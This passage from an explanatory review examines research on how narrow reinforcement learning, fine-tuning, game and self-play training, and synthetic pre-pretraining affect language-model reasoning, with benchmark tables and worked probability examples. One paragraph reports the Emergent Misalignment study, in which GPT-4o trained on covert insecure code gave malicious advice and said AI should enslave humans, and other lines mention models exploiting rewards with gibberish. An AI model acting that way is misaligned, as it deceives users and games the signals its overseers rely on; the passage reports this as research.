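Some of the losses also look like changes of habit. In one tool-use test, Qwen had to request five facts about axolotls from a database. Before training, it made one correct request. Afterwards it made the same request, but then invented the rest of the conversation and repeated the request, which made its answer wrong. It could still use the tool, but it had picked up a habit of writing more.

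Supervised fine-tuning did more damage than RL. Cheng and colleagues trained both models to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose to 63%, much higher than with RL, but it got worse on ten of the 14 other benchmarks, and Gemma got worse on all 14. Both models scored 0% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains a false claim. Always answering "yes" would score higher, so the models had probably stopped giving answers in the required form. Benchmarks of this kind therefore exaggerate how much knowledge a model has lost.

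Qwen improved more when the researchers added 5,000 programming problems to its RL training. Its programming scores rose, and so did its scores on AIME 2024 (from 33.1% to 46.2%) and planning (from 66.1% to 72.1%). This fits the idea that varied tasks favour general skills, though Qwen became slightly worse at following instructions.

### Solving more problems, or the same ones more often

A model's score can rise because it solves problems it could never solve before, or because it more often solves those it already solved occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these with *Pass@N*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

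Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one 50% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 45% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but Pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because it can no longer solve the second, even with 1,024 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solved more problems than the original models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that longer RL training can widen the range of problems a model solves.

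Cheng and colleagues found both patterns. On AIME 2024, mathematics training raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 15.7% to 33.5% but reduced its Pass@1024 from 90% to 83.3%. (The Pass@1 figures differ slightly from those in the table because the researchers used different settings.) On BoxNet, a planning puzzle, Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's Pass@1 on BoxNet fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. Gains in Pass@1024 tended to be large where the original model rarely succeeded.

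The AIME result is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The fall from 90% to 83.3% is a loss of two questions out of 30. In 1,024 attempts at each, the original model had solved one of them three times and the other once. On AIME 2025, Qwen gained two questions. Neither change is statistically significant. A model that fails a question 1,024 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 0.3% on it, so Qwen might still be able to solve the two lost questions.

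The clearest examples come from CodeContests, a set of programming problems. In one, the program must add up the differences between every pair in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The list has about five billion pairs, so a program that checks each one takes too long, but a program that sorts the list first can finish quickly. The original Qwen solved this problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, it never did, and every program it wrote ran out of time. On a problem about switching on lamps, successes rose from none to 74 after training. Of the 377 problems, the trained Qwen failed to solve 22 that the original had solved and solved 12 that the original had not, although its Pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

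Pass@N also counts lucky answers, a flaw that favours the original model. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model guessing at random would almost certainly get every question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. The original Qwen's Pass@1024 of 100% on this test is therefore very weak evidence that it understands science. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that comparisons between original and trained models can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

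### How training changes a model's choice of strategy

Cheng and colleagues also looked at how Qwen reached its answers. They collected 16 responses to each of 240 questions, both before and after mathematics training. Another language model described the strategy in each response and grouped responses that used the same one. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, for example, the original model used three methods across its 16 responses, and the trained model used the most common of those methods every time.

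But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 responses to the same question. On another programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model used a faster search 11 times out of 16.

The analysis doesn't show that RL created these strategies, because the original model may already have used them occasionally. A strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. A second set of 16 responses from the original model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, and the size of that difference would be a useful baseline. The analysis can't explain why Qwen's range increased most on BoxNet, because the 240 questions didn't include that task.

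Cheng and colleagues developed a mathematical theory of strategy selection to explain how the same training can help with one task and harm another. In their theory, a model responds by choosing a strategy from a fixed list and then trying to carry it out. RL makes a strategy more likely if it works on the training problems, and this preference carries over to new problems that the model represents in a similar way. If training continues long enough, only the strategies with the most support from the training problems remain, in the same proportions to one another as at the start.

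Suppose a model would approach a new task with strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. The training problems support A and B equally and don't support C.

| Strategy | Probability before | Supported in training | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 |
| B | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 |
| C | 0.2 | No | 0 |

If the new task needs B, and the model always carries out B correctly, its success rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If the task needs C, its success rate falls from 20% to zero, whereas the original model would have had an 89% chance of solving that task in ten attempts. The same training problems can therefore raise or lower success on a new task, depending on which strategy it needs.

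The same mechanism can increase the range of problems a model solves. Suppose a model uses an unsupported strategy 90% of the time, a supported one 9.9% of the time and another supported one 0.1% of the time, and only the last works on the new task. If training removes the first strategy and raises the last to 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds rises from about 10% to 63%. The model is only using a strategy it already had more often, but this can look like learning a new one.

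The theory also suggests why supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting. RL rewards any strategy that gives the right answer, but fine-tuning strengthens only the ones in the worked examples. If all the examples used A, the model would lose B as well as C. Qwen may have forgotten less than Gemma because a larger Qwen model wrote the examples, so their strategies were closer to the ones Qwen already tended to use.

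This is a plausible account of how one process can cause both transfer and forgetting, but it can't show that RL never creates new strategies, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies. It also assumes that training doesn't change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task. In a real model, training usually stops long before a strategy's probability reaches zero.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how predictable the improvements are. They fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing power used. On AIME 2024, the simplest curve predicts a gain of about four points for each doubling of computing power. The curves predicted later scores well in mathematics, the trained subject, but were less reliable for programming and planning, which were not part of the training.

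### Training on games

Games are a more demanding test of transfer because they have little in common with school subjects. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on two simple games. In Snake, the model steers a snake towards apples on a 10 by 10 board while avoiding collisions. In Rotation, it compares two pictures of an object and decides whether the rotation between them is 90 or 180 degrees. The training used 36,000 examples of each game and no mathematics problems.

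The model's average score on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, and its geometry score rose from 44.8% to 57.1%. Its score on questions about counting and arithmetic in scenes of 3D blocks rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. The model also kept its general ability to understand images. Training on Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while training on Rotation helped most with angles and lengths, so part of what carried over was fairly specific to each game.

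Xie and colleagues emphasise that their game-trained model did better than MM-Eureka, which other researchers had trained on mathematics itself. The game-trained model led by only half a point on the three mathematics tests but by nearly 29 points in geometry. On one of the two geometry tests, MM-Eureka scored 3.8%, far below the untrained model's 45.6%, which looks like a problem with the format of its answers. On the other, MM-Eureka did slightly better than the game-trained model.

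The game prompts also contained some mathematics. The researchers had GPT-4o write advice for playing Snake, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. When they trained a model on Snake without this advice, its mathematics score barely changed, from 47.7% to 48.0%. With the advice, it reached 49.4%. The small gain in mathematics therefore seems to come mainly from the added advice. The score on the block questions, however, rose to 80.4% even without it.

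The improvement depended on correct rewards. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves in Snake with random ones, the model's average score across mathematics, geometry and block questions was 49.4%, almost the same as the untrained model's 49.1%. With correct rewards it was 62.3%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same Snake data reduced the average to 47.2%, mostly because mathematics and geometry scores fell.

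The model also improved on some Atari games it hadn't practised. Its total score over seven games rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of those points came from Ms. Pac-Man, and its score on Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

Self-play offers a purer test because the model gets no human advice about how to win. An earlier method, SPIRAL, rewarded a language model only for winning simple text games against itself. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared SPIRAL with a method that also rewards the model for reasoning in a general way. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck.

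In Stratagem, GPT-4 reads the model's reasoning and gives it two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. "King beats Queen" scores low, and listing the possible cases and calculating the average result of each scores high. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops over the course of the game. The training signal is:

A(new) = A(game) × φ + 0.2 × ψ

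Here A(game) measures how much better or worse the result was than the model's usual result in that role. If A(game) is 1, a win with fully abstract and developing reasoning gives 1.2. A win with reasoning that relied only on game-specific rules of thumb and became worse gives −0.2, so training would discourage it.

| Benchmark | Subject | Original model | SPIRAL | Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
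| MATH500 | Mathematics | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | Competition mathematics | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| Minerva Math | Mathematics | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | 47.2 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.9 |

The SPIRAL column is the better evidence for emergence. A model trained only to win three small games improved on seven of nine benchmarks, including programming. Its reasoning also became more abstract, although training didn't reward abstraction. On a scale from 1 to 5, human readers who didn't know which model they were reading rated its reasoning 3.24 for abstraction and the original model's 2.48.

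Stratagem did better on most tests, but its designers aimed at generality. They instructed GPT-4 to judge whether the reasoning would be useful in fields such as mathematics and coding. This built generality into the training objective, and the comparison suggests that it helped. However, Stratagem's advantage in competition mathematics rests on few questions, with a gain of three out of 30 on AIME 2024.

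Both models may also have improved partly for the simpler reason that the games gave them practice with the format of the mathematics tests. In both tasks, the model was told to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A model fresh from pretraining doesn't reliably follow such instructions, so practice at any task with this format could raise its scores.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, compared games and school subjects more directly. GlyphBench is a collection of more than 360 game tasks displayed as grids of text characters. The researchers used the same method to train three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one on 100 of these tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three copies and the original model on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles whose answers a computer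 can check.

| Training | Accuracy on Reasoning Gym | Gain over original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.04% | – |
| 100 programming problems | 58.98% | 2.94 points |
| 100 mathematics problems | 62.29% | 6.25 points |
| 100 game tasks | 63.48% | 7.44 points |

Training on games gave the best results, but the lead over mathematics is small, and the mathematics training was unusually thin. Cheng and colleagues used 48,000 problems, while this model saw the same 100 repeatedly. A game task can produce a new starting position each time, so the experiment compares varied practice with repetitive practice as well as games with mathematics. The researchers estimated the lead at between 0.4 and 2 points, but this range reflects only the choice of test problems, and a second training run might give a different result.

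Reasoning Gym also contains games and grid puzzles, and practice at games probably helps with those directly. But the game-trained model did best on algebra too, which is harder to explain by practice at games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found no clear change on more practical tests, which involved mathematics competitions and repairing real software.

### Which subjects benefit

Transfer seems to depend at least as much on the subject a model is tested on as on the one it practised. In the GlyphBench experiment, game training gave the best results on algebra, graph problems and ARC-style grid puzzles, while mathematics training gave the best results on geometry and a puzzle category called cognition. A model can therefore improve at algebra without training on it, and mathematics training helps with puzzles that contain little mathematics.

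Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, using GURU, a set of 92,000 problems in six domains. Models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other domains. They improved substantially at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables only when trained on those tasks directly.

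The researchers attribute this to pretraining, where models learn a lot about mathematics, code and science because the internet is full of them, but less about the other three domains, which are rarer there. If so, practice in one domain can bring out knowledge of another only if the model already has that knowledge. That would seriously limit what can emerge from narrow training, since the work that forecasters most want to know about includes tasks with few written examples, such as running a company. The results for the rarer domains also suggest that RL can teach new skills when the model practises them directly, but this isn't transfer.

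### Narrow training that changes behaviour

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also have broad effects on a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples to have users request insecure code for a computer security class, so it depended on the apparent intention behind the code. This is good evidence that narrow training can change something a model uses in many situations. But GPT-4o could already have written malicious advice, and training on insecure code didn't make it better at solving unfamiliar problems.

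### Creating reasoning or eliciting it

The best evidence that narrow training mostly elicits existing abilities is that very different kinds of practice produce similar gains. On the questions about 3D blocks, the starting model scored 54.9%. After training on Snake, it scored 82.6%, and three of the models that other researchers had trained from it on mathematics or visual reasoning scored between 79% and 84%. When Feng and colleagues used their method with tic-tac-toe alone, the model scored 76.4% on MATH500, slightly higher than with all three games. Tic-tac-toe is unlikely to teach school mathematics, so the practice probably taught the model to work carefully through problems using mathematics it had learned in pretraining.

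Some researchers have improved models' performance in mathematics with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. Random rewards don't help everywhere, as the Snake experiment shows, but because they sometimes do, a higher score after RL isn't enough to show that a model has learned to reason in a new way.

The best evidence that training can create new abilities comes from problems the original model almost never solves. Qwen solved the lamp problem in none of 1,024 attempts before training and in 7% of attempts afterwards. Its original success rate was very probably below 0.3%, so training increased it by a factor of at least 25 or so. RL can also produce useful habits that nobody demonstrated to the model. For example, OpenAI's o3 learned to check its own programs.

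But the distinction between creating and eliciting becomes less clear for long chains of reasoning. A language model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so one can always say that the original model could already produce the right answer. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and the original model gets each one right 30% of the time. It would complete the solution about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raised its reliability to 95% per step, it would succeed 36% of the time. So training that only makes a model more reliable at steps it could already do can create a practical ability to complete the whole solution.

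This makes elicitation more important than critics of RL sometimes imply, but narrow training alone still isn't enough to produce general reasoning. The model needs a reasonable chance of getting each step right, and in these experiments that comes from broad pretraining. Training on other subjects helped much less where pretraining had supplied little, as with GURU's logic puzzles and tables.

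## Experiments that train reasoning first

Most experiments on transfer start with a model already trained on internet text. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a general reasoner should instead learn to reason first, through reinforcement learning on artificial tasks that require no knowledge of the world, and should get its knowledge from a separate memory. Their case for built-in generality is unusually thorough because they would change the training objective, the curriculum and the architecture.

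### The case against starting with text

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, usually a word or part of a word. Suppose a model trains on "5+3=8", "2+1=3" and "4+7=11". It can learn that an equals sign follows a plus sign and a number, and so predict part of every line correctly without being able to add. Han and colleagues expect models to learn many shortcuts like this, which work on familiar material and fail elsewhere. For example, when told to write Python with list positions counted from one, many models still count from zero, as Python normally does.

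Han and colleagues call most internet text *passive data* because it records the results of people's reasoning and often leaves out the steps. For example, a page might say "3 × 4 = 12" without the intermediate step "4 + 4 + 4". Text that includes the steps is scarce, so they want models to produce their own through reinforcement learning.

The addition example is weaker than it looks, because a model that has learned only where the equals sign goes will still get the sum wrong, and next-token prediction penalises that mistake too. Training therefore still pushes the model to learn addition, although the easy tokens dilute that pressure. Training by reward doesn't prevent shortcuts either, since KataGo learned mainly through self-play and was still beaten by the ring trap.

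Learning a language by reward alone is also impractical, because a model with random weights would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular ten-token answer at random is about one in 10^46. With ten symbols, the chance is one in ten billion, and shorter answers are easy to find. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with logic games that use few symbols and gradually making them harder. Developers would then keep the middle layers and replace the layers that handle input and output, so that the same network could work with words.

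The finished system would look at only a small amount of text at a time, so it would have fewer coincidental patterns to pick up. It would learn to fetch the information it needs from an external memory and to write its own notes there. Someone could move it into a new field by adding that field's facts to the memory.

### Three tests of the idea

Han and colleagues take AlphaZero's advantage over AlphaGo as a sign that imitating people had held AlphaGo back. Because the two programs differed in other ways too, the researchers ran a more controlled comparison on a small 9 by 9 Go board. One agent learned only through self-play. Another first imitated about 81,000 human games and then improved through RL. During RL, the researchers penalised it for drifting from the moves it had learned to imitate, as developers commonly do with language models.

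The self-play agent won every game against an agent that had only imitated people. Against the agent that had imitated people and then practised, it won 66% of games when the penalty was weak and 92% when the penalty was five times as strong.

Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, the two agents could play equally well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tying an agent to human play limits it, but not that imitation does permanent damage. Han and colleagues reply that language models usually need such a penalty, since without it the models can learn to produce gibberish that earns a high reward. Self-play also suits Go far better than it would suit medicine or law.

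Their second test used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each question gave a vector of three numbers, such as [−2, −1, 0], and asked which of four other vectors was perpendicular to it. The model can check an answer by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which must come to zero. The correct choice here was [0, 0, 2]. The training and test sets had 100 questions each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

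| Training | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88 | 89 |
| Imitation only | 100 | 82 |
| Imitation, then RL | 100 | 80 |
| RL only | 94 | 93 |

RL alone did better than imitation followed by RL, mostly because imitation made the model worse. The original model had already scored 89%, and RL alone added only four correct answers out of 100, which could easily be chance. The imitation examples gave only the letter of the correct answer, and the model went through them 100 times. It learned to reply with a letter and stopped showing its working, which left RL with no working to improve.

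This shows that imitating bare answers can suppress a model's reasoning, but not that pretraining on text does so. The original model could already work through these problems, and had gained that ability from pretraining and later instruction training. Han and colleagues call the test a proxy, because training a language model from scratch by reward was too difficult to attempt.

The third test measured whether models could apply familiar methods in two unfamiliar programming languages, Brainfuck and Befunge. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which mostly move between memory cells and add or subtract one. To print the letter K, whose numerical code is 75, a short program adds ten to a cell seven times, adds five more and outputs the result. Befunge arranges its instructions on a grid and can run them in any direction. The prompts explained the rules and included one to ten example programs.

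Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, averaged 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. With ten examples, the models averaged 88% at printing two-letter words in Befunge, but almost zero at calculating factorials and Fibonacci numbers. They could adapt an example to new letters but couldn't build a different kind of program. However, the researchers tested only one Fibonacci problem and 15 factorial problems.

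In Brainfuck, o1 did far better than the other models. With ten examples, it scored 65.5% at printing words but only 1% at sorting five items. OpenAI had trained o1 extensively with RL after ordinary pretraining, so its lead suggests that RL helps even when pretraining comes first. Sorting in Brainfuck would also be hard for most programmers, because it takes a lot of careful bookkeeping. The failures show that the models' programming skill did not transfer well, but they don't establish that next-token prediction was the cause. To show that, the researchers would need to compare these models with one trained in the way they recommend.

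### Objections to separating reasoning from knowledge

Han and colleagues consider that reasoning and knowledge may be inseparable. Their example is the sentence "The coffee was unbearably hot, so he poured it into a ...". Most people would choose "porcelain cup" over "metal cup", but they might be remembering what people usually do or inferring what would happen to someone holding hot metal. An agent that often faces the same problem may also benefit from storing its conclusion and skipping the reasoning next time. Han and colleagues accept this, but they want the agent to be able to separate reasoning from knowledge when it meets something new.

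That ability is useful, but it doesn't obviously require separate modules. A doctor's knowledge of medicine affects which explanations she considers, and she would reason badly about a patient if she had to look up every fact. A system with a small working memory could have the same problem, because it must know enough to search for the right thing.

They also acknowledge that RL takes a lot of computation, since the model has to generate its own attempts instead of learning from existing text. Artificial tasks could also be too narrow, leaving the model with habits that don't help with language. In 2025, it was still unclear which tasks to use and how to transfer the resulting skills to language. Several groups have since tried to answer these questions.

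### Training on cellular automata

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, March 2026) is the most direct follow-up, and shares two researchers, Han and Pulkit Agrawal, with the earlier work. It tested *pre-pretraining*, a short stage of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. The data come from cellular automata, grids of cells that repeatedly change according to a rule about their neighbours. Conway's Game of Life is a well-known example.

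The researchers generate the data as follows.

1. They fill a 12 by 12 grid with random cells, each in one of ten states.
2. They create a rule by giving a tiny neural network random weights. The network takes in a cell and its eight neighbours and outputs the cell's next state. They never train this network.
3. They apply the rule to every cell at once, many times over, and record each grid.
4. They discard a sequence if an ordinary file compressor can shrink it to half its size or less, because it is too predictable.
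5. They divide each grid into 36 blocks of four cells and turn each block into a token. A sequence of 2,048 tokens covers about 53 successive grids.

A language model then learns to predict the next token. Every sequence has its own rule, so memorising earlier sequences helps little. The model has to work out the current rule from the grids it has seen so far, much as a person does in an unfamiliar game.

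Lee and colleagues warmed up models on 164 million tokens of this data, then trained them on ordinary text, mathematics or code. The models had 400 million to 3 billion weights. Performance was measured by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better. In the main tests, the warm-up reduced perplexity by about 4–6% compared with starting from random weights. The largest model trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. It matched the final score of the model without the warm-up after about 61 billion tokens, or 1.6 times as fast.

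Lee and colleagues gave another model a warm-up of 1.6 billion extra tokens of text, nearly ten times the amount of automata data. The model that started with automata still ended with 5% lower perplexity, so extra training alone can't explain its advantage.

The effects on reasoning were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Pass@32 rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of varied tasks, Pass@4 rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The researchers found no statistically significant gain in programming on HumanEval.

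These experiments support part of Han and colleagues' proposal, because they suggest that a model can learn something useful for language from data without any words or facts. They weaken another part, because the models were trained only to predict the next token, the objective that Han and colleagues blame for shallow learning. Next-token prediction seems to be a reasonable way to teach a model to infer rules when the sequence leaves few shortcuts. Shallow learning from internet text may therefore come more from the data than from the objective.

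### Training on simple procedures

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used even simpler data, sequences generated by short algorithms. Some examples require the model to sort symbols, remove duplicates or combine two lists. Others contain correctly nested brackets, or a row of cells that changes according to a fixed rule.

The first experiments tested very small transformers on basic skills. In one test, the model saw 30 labelled items and had to recall the item with a given label. Training it on nested brackets first raised its accuracy from about 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols in the training sequences, which destroyed the pattern. It also largely disappeared when they kept the trained weights but scrambled their positions within each layer, which shows that the earlier training had taught the network a particular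 structure, not just given it weights of a convenient size.

Different procedures taught different skills, and some lowered accuracy on certain tasks. Training a small model to remove duplicates raised its accuracy at sorting from 82.7% to 93.5%, but lowered it at one form of addition from 76.4% to 44.6%. The researchers got better results by combining parts of two networks. They took the *attention layers*, which select relevant parts of the input, from a model trained to remove duplicates, and the remaining processing layers from a model trained on cellular automata. After further training on each test task, the combined model averaged 89.3% across four tasks, compared with 57.4% for a model without the initial training.

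This looks more like a collection of specialised skills than a general core of reasoning. A designer who wanted a general reasoner would need some idea of which skills to include.

Jiang and colleagues also tested larger models, with up to 1.3 billion weights. Training first on a few million tokens of procedural data, between 0.1% and 0.3% of the total, was enough to improve later training on text, code and mathematics. In one set of experiments, models with this warm-up needed only 55% of the original text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to do as well as models without it.

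The model saved about 295 million tokens of text from a dataset of 655 million. If the warm-up gives every model a head start of that size, it would save only about 0.003% of a ten-trillion-token training run, but if it saves a constant proportion, it would save about 45%. Lee and colleagues found that their speed advantage grew during training on 98 billion tokens. This is evidence against a fixed head start, but it doesn't show what happens with a hundred times as much data.

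The two groups also disagree about where the useful learning is stored. Lee and colleagues found that the attention layers mattered most, and that keeping some of the other layers made later training on web text worse. Jiang and colleagues found that the other layers helped more with ordinary text, while attention helped more with code. The groups used different artificial data, so both findings could be right. Nobody yet has a good general explanation of why these warm-ups work.

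### How specific the benefits are

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (September 2026), Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues looked more closely at what a model gains. They used a *stack*, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. The model sees a series of instructions, such as "add A, add B, remove, add C", and must state what is left, in this case A and C. To do this reliably, it has to keep track of the stack after every step.

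The researchers first trained models with 135 million and 360 million weights on this task, using about 1% of the pretraining budget, and then trained them on ordinary text. Finally, they fine-tuned the models to answer questions that require several facts. For example, to say where the director of a certain film was born, a model must first identify the director.

The largest improvement was 3.9 points on MuSiQue, a test that scores answers from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the correct answer. The models were no better at predicting text, and the larger one was slightly worse. They improved mostly on questions where each step depends on the previous one, and did not improve consistently on questions that compare separate facts, such as which of two films is older. This pattern fits the stack task, where every instruction acts on the result of the last.

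Changing one rule removed the benefit. In a *queue*, the first item added is the first removed, so the same instructions leave B and C. The models learned to predict text about equally well after either task, but those that started with the queue did worse on the question-answering tests than models with no warm-up.

This is some of the best evidence on whether training reasoning first produces general reasoning, and it is discouraging. If practice at following instructions step by step created a broad ability, training on the queue should have helped too. Training on the stack seems to have given the network a fairly specific inductive bias that suits chains of dependent steps. That bias is useful, but to get general reasoning, a developer would have to find many others and make them work together.

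The timing results fit Han and colleagues' argument better. The stack task helped most when it came before any text, less when the researchers inserted it partway through pretraining, and not at all on average when they added it at the end. The early advantage remained after billions of tokens of text. So, at least for small models, developers can't always add a missing ability later by training on the same task. Repeating the task during pretraining raised scores on two of the question-answering tests and lowered them on the third.

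### Adding reward to pretraining

None of these warm-ups uses reward. Other research has applied RL during pretraining itself, using ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, a paper led by Microsoft researchers, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason before predicting the next token and rewarded it for a correct prediction. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had a similar aim in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025).

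Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a project at the chipmaker NVIDIA, gave a more finely graded reward:

r = log p(next token, given the text and a thought) − log q(next token, given the text alone)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the correct token after writing a short chain of reasoning, and q is the probability given by a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning first. Suppose a text says that a train left at 3:40 and took 25 minutes, so it arrived at "4:05". If the copy gives "05" a probability of 10% and the model gives it 80% after doing the sum, the reward is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. Reasoning that made the correct token less likely would earn a negative reward.

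This addresses the addition example well. Both versions of the model can predict the equals sign in "4+7=11" almost perfectly, so thinking brings no reward there. It is rewarded only where it helps, as it might in predicting the 11.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested the method on two models, then gave each the same further training as an ordinary version of that model. The table shows average percentage scores on mathematics and science tests.

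| Model | Pretraining | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | With rewarded thoughts | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | Ordinary | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B | With rewarded thoughts | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The gap between the versions narrows, although the researchers describe the gains as compounding. For the larger model, the gap falls from 18.5 points to 2.8, so ordinary later training also provides most of the early benefit. The remaining lead is still useful. Extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the method's advantage. In another test, the small model averaged 43.4% with rewarded thoughts, compared with 38.0% for a version that used the same computing power to train on 35 times as much data.

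They also got slightly better results without a penalty for drifting from the original model. Han and colleagues had thought that RL on language models would generally not work without one. But the test was short, and a longer training run gives a model more time to learn to exploit its reward.

These experiments still don't train reasoning first. The larger NVIDIA model trained on 19.8 trillion tokens of text before it received any reward for thinking. According to Hatamizadeh and colleagues, Microsoft's demonstrations used models that already reasoned well. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that Microsoft's method uses too much computing power.

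Another criticism, made in *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), is that predicting the next piece of text is only a proxy for reasoning well. If a web page contains a wrong answer, a thought that leads to the same wrong answer earns a reward. Rewarding success at an actual task avoids this, but again requires problems whose answers a computer can check.

### How much text a model needs first

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, addressed the question more directly by starting reinforcement learning (RL) at different points in pretraining. They pretrained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with RL on mathematics problems.

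After the model had trained on only 4 billion tokens of text, RL raised its score on GSM8K from about 2% to 18%, though some repeats of the experiment with different random choices failed at this stage. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did as well as first training the model to imitate worked solutions and then applying RL.

They also found evidence that imitation can limit later learning. RL raised both Pass@1 and Pass@32 when it came directly after pretraining, but when it followed imitation, Pass@1 rose and Pass@32 fell. Imitation also lowered scores on tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. This agrees with the results of training on mathematics, where fine-tuning caused more forgetting than RL.

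But the same experiments count against the stronger claim that pretraining on text traps a model in poor ways of reasoning. On harder problems, RL was less effective until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining. This text increased the gain from RL much more than quadrupling the model's size did. Han and colleagues would expect some text to help, since it makes a correct answer easier to find, but they would also expect it to do harm later. Bansal and colleagues found no sign of such harm at this scale.

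### What success at scale would look like

A convincing test would train two large models from random weights. One would train first on artificial tasks, ideally with reinforcement learning, and then on text, while the other would train on text throughout. Both would need the same total computing power, including what is used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, and the same training afterwards. The text would need to total trillions of tokens, because an advantage at 10 billion tokens may disappear after training on a thousand times as many.

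If a warm-up on artificial tasks teaches general reasoning, the model that had it should learn unfamiliar kinds of work from fewer examples than the other model, including work that looks nothing like those tasks. Lower perplexity alone would not be enough evidence. New programming languages would be a fair test if neither model had practised them, as would the games of ARC-AGI-3. Researchers should also check whether one warm-up helps across many fields. If each field needs a different one, the method would be useful for building specialist models rather than general ones.

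The experiments with cellular automata, procedures and stacks all used ordinary transformers, so they don't test Han and colleagues' proposal for a separate memory. Researchers could test it by replacing the memory's contents with facts from a new field and checking whether the same reasoning network can use them.

Microsoft, Tencent and NVIDIA have published research on using rewards during pretraining, but these papers don't show whether any frontier developer has trained a leading model this way from the start. A laboratory could have tried it without publishing the result, especially if it failed.

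## Specialised and general systems compared

In 2024, OpenAI entered a programming contest with a system specialised for it, then tested a more general successor on the same problems. The general system did much better, with far less help from hand-written software. This supports the view that general reasoning emerges without being built in. However, the two systems differed in more than specialisation, and other researchers later improved their results a lot by using the kind of software OpenAI had left out.

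### Programming contests

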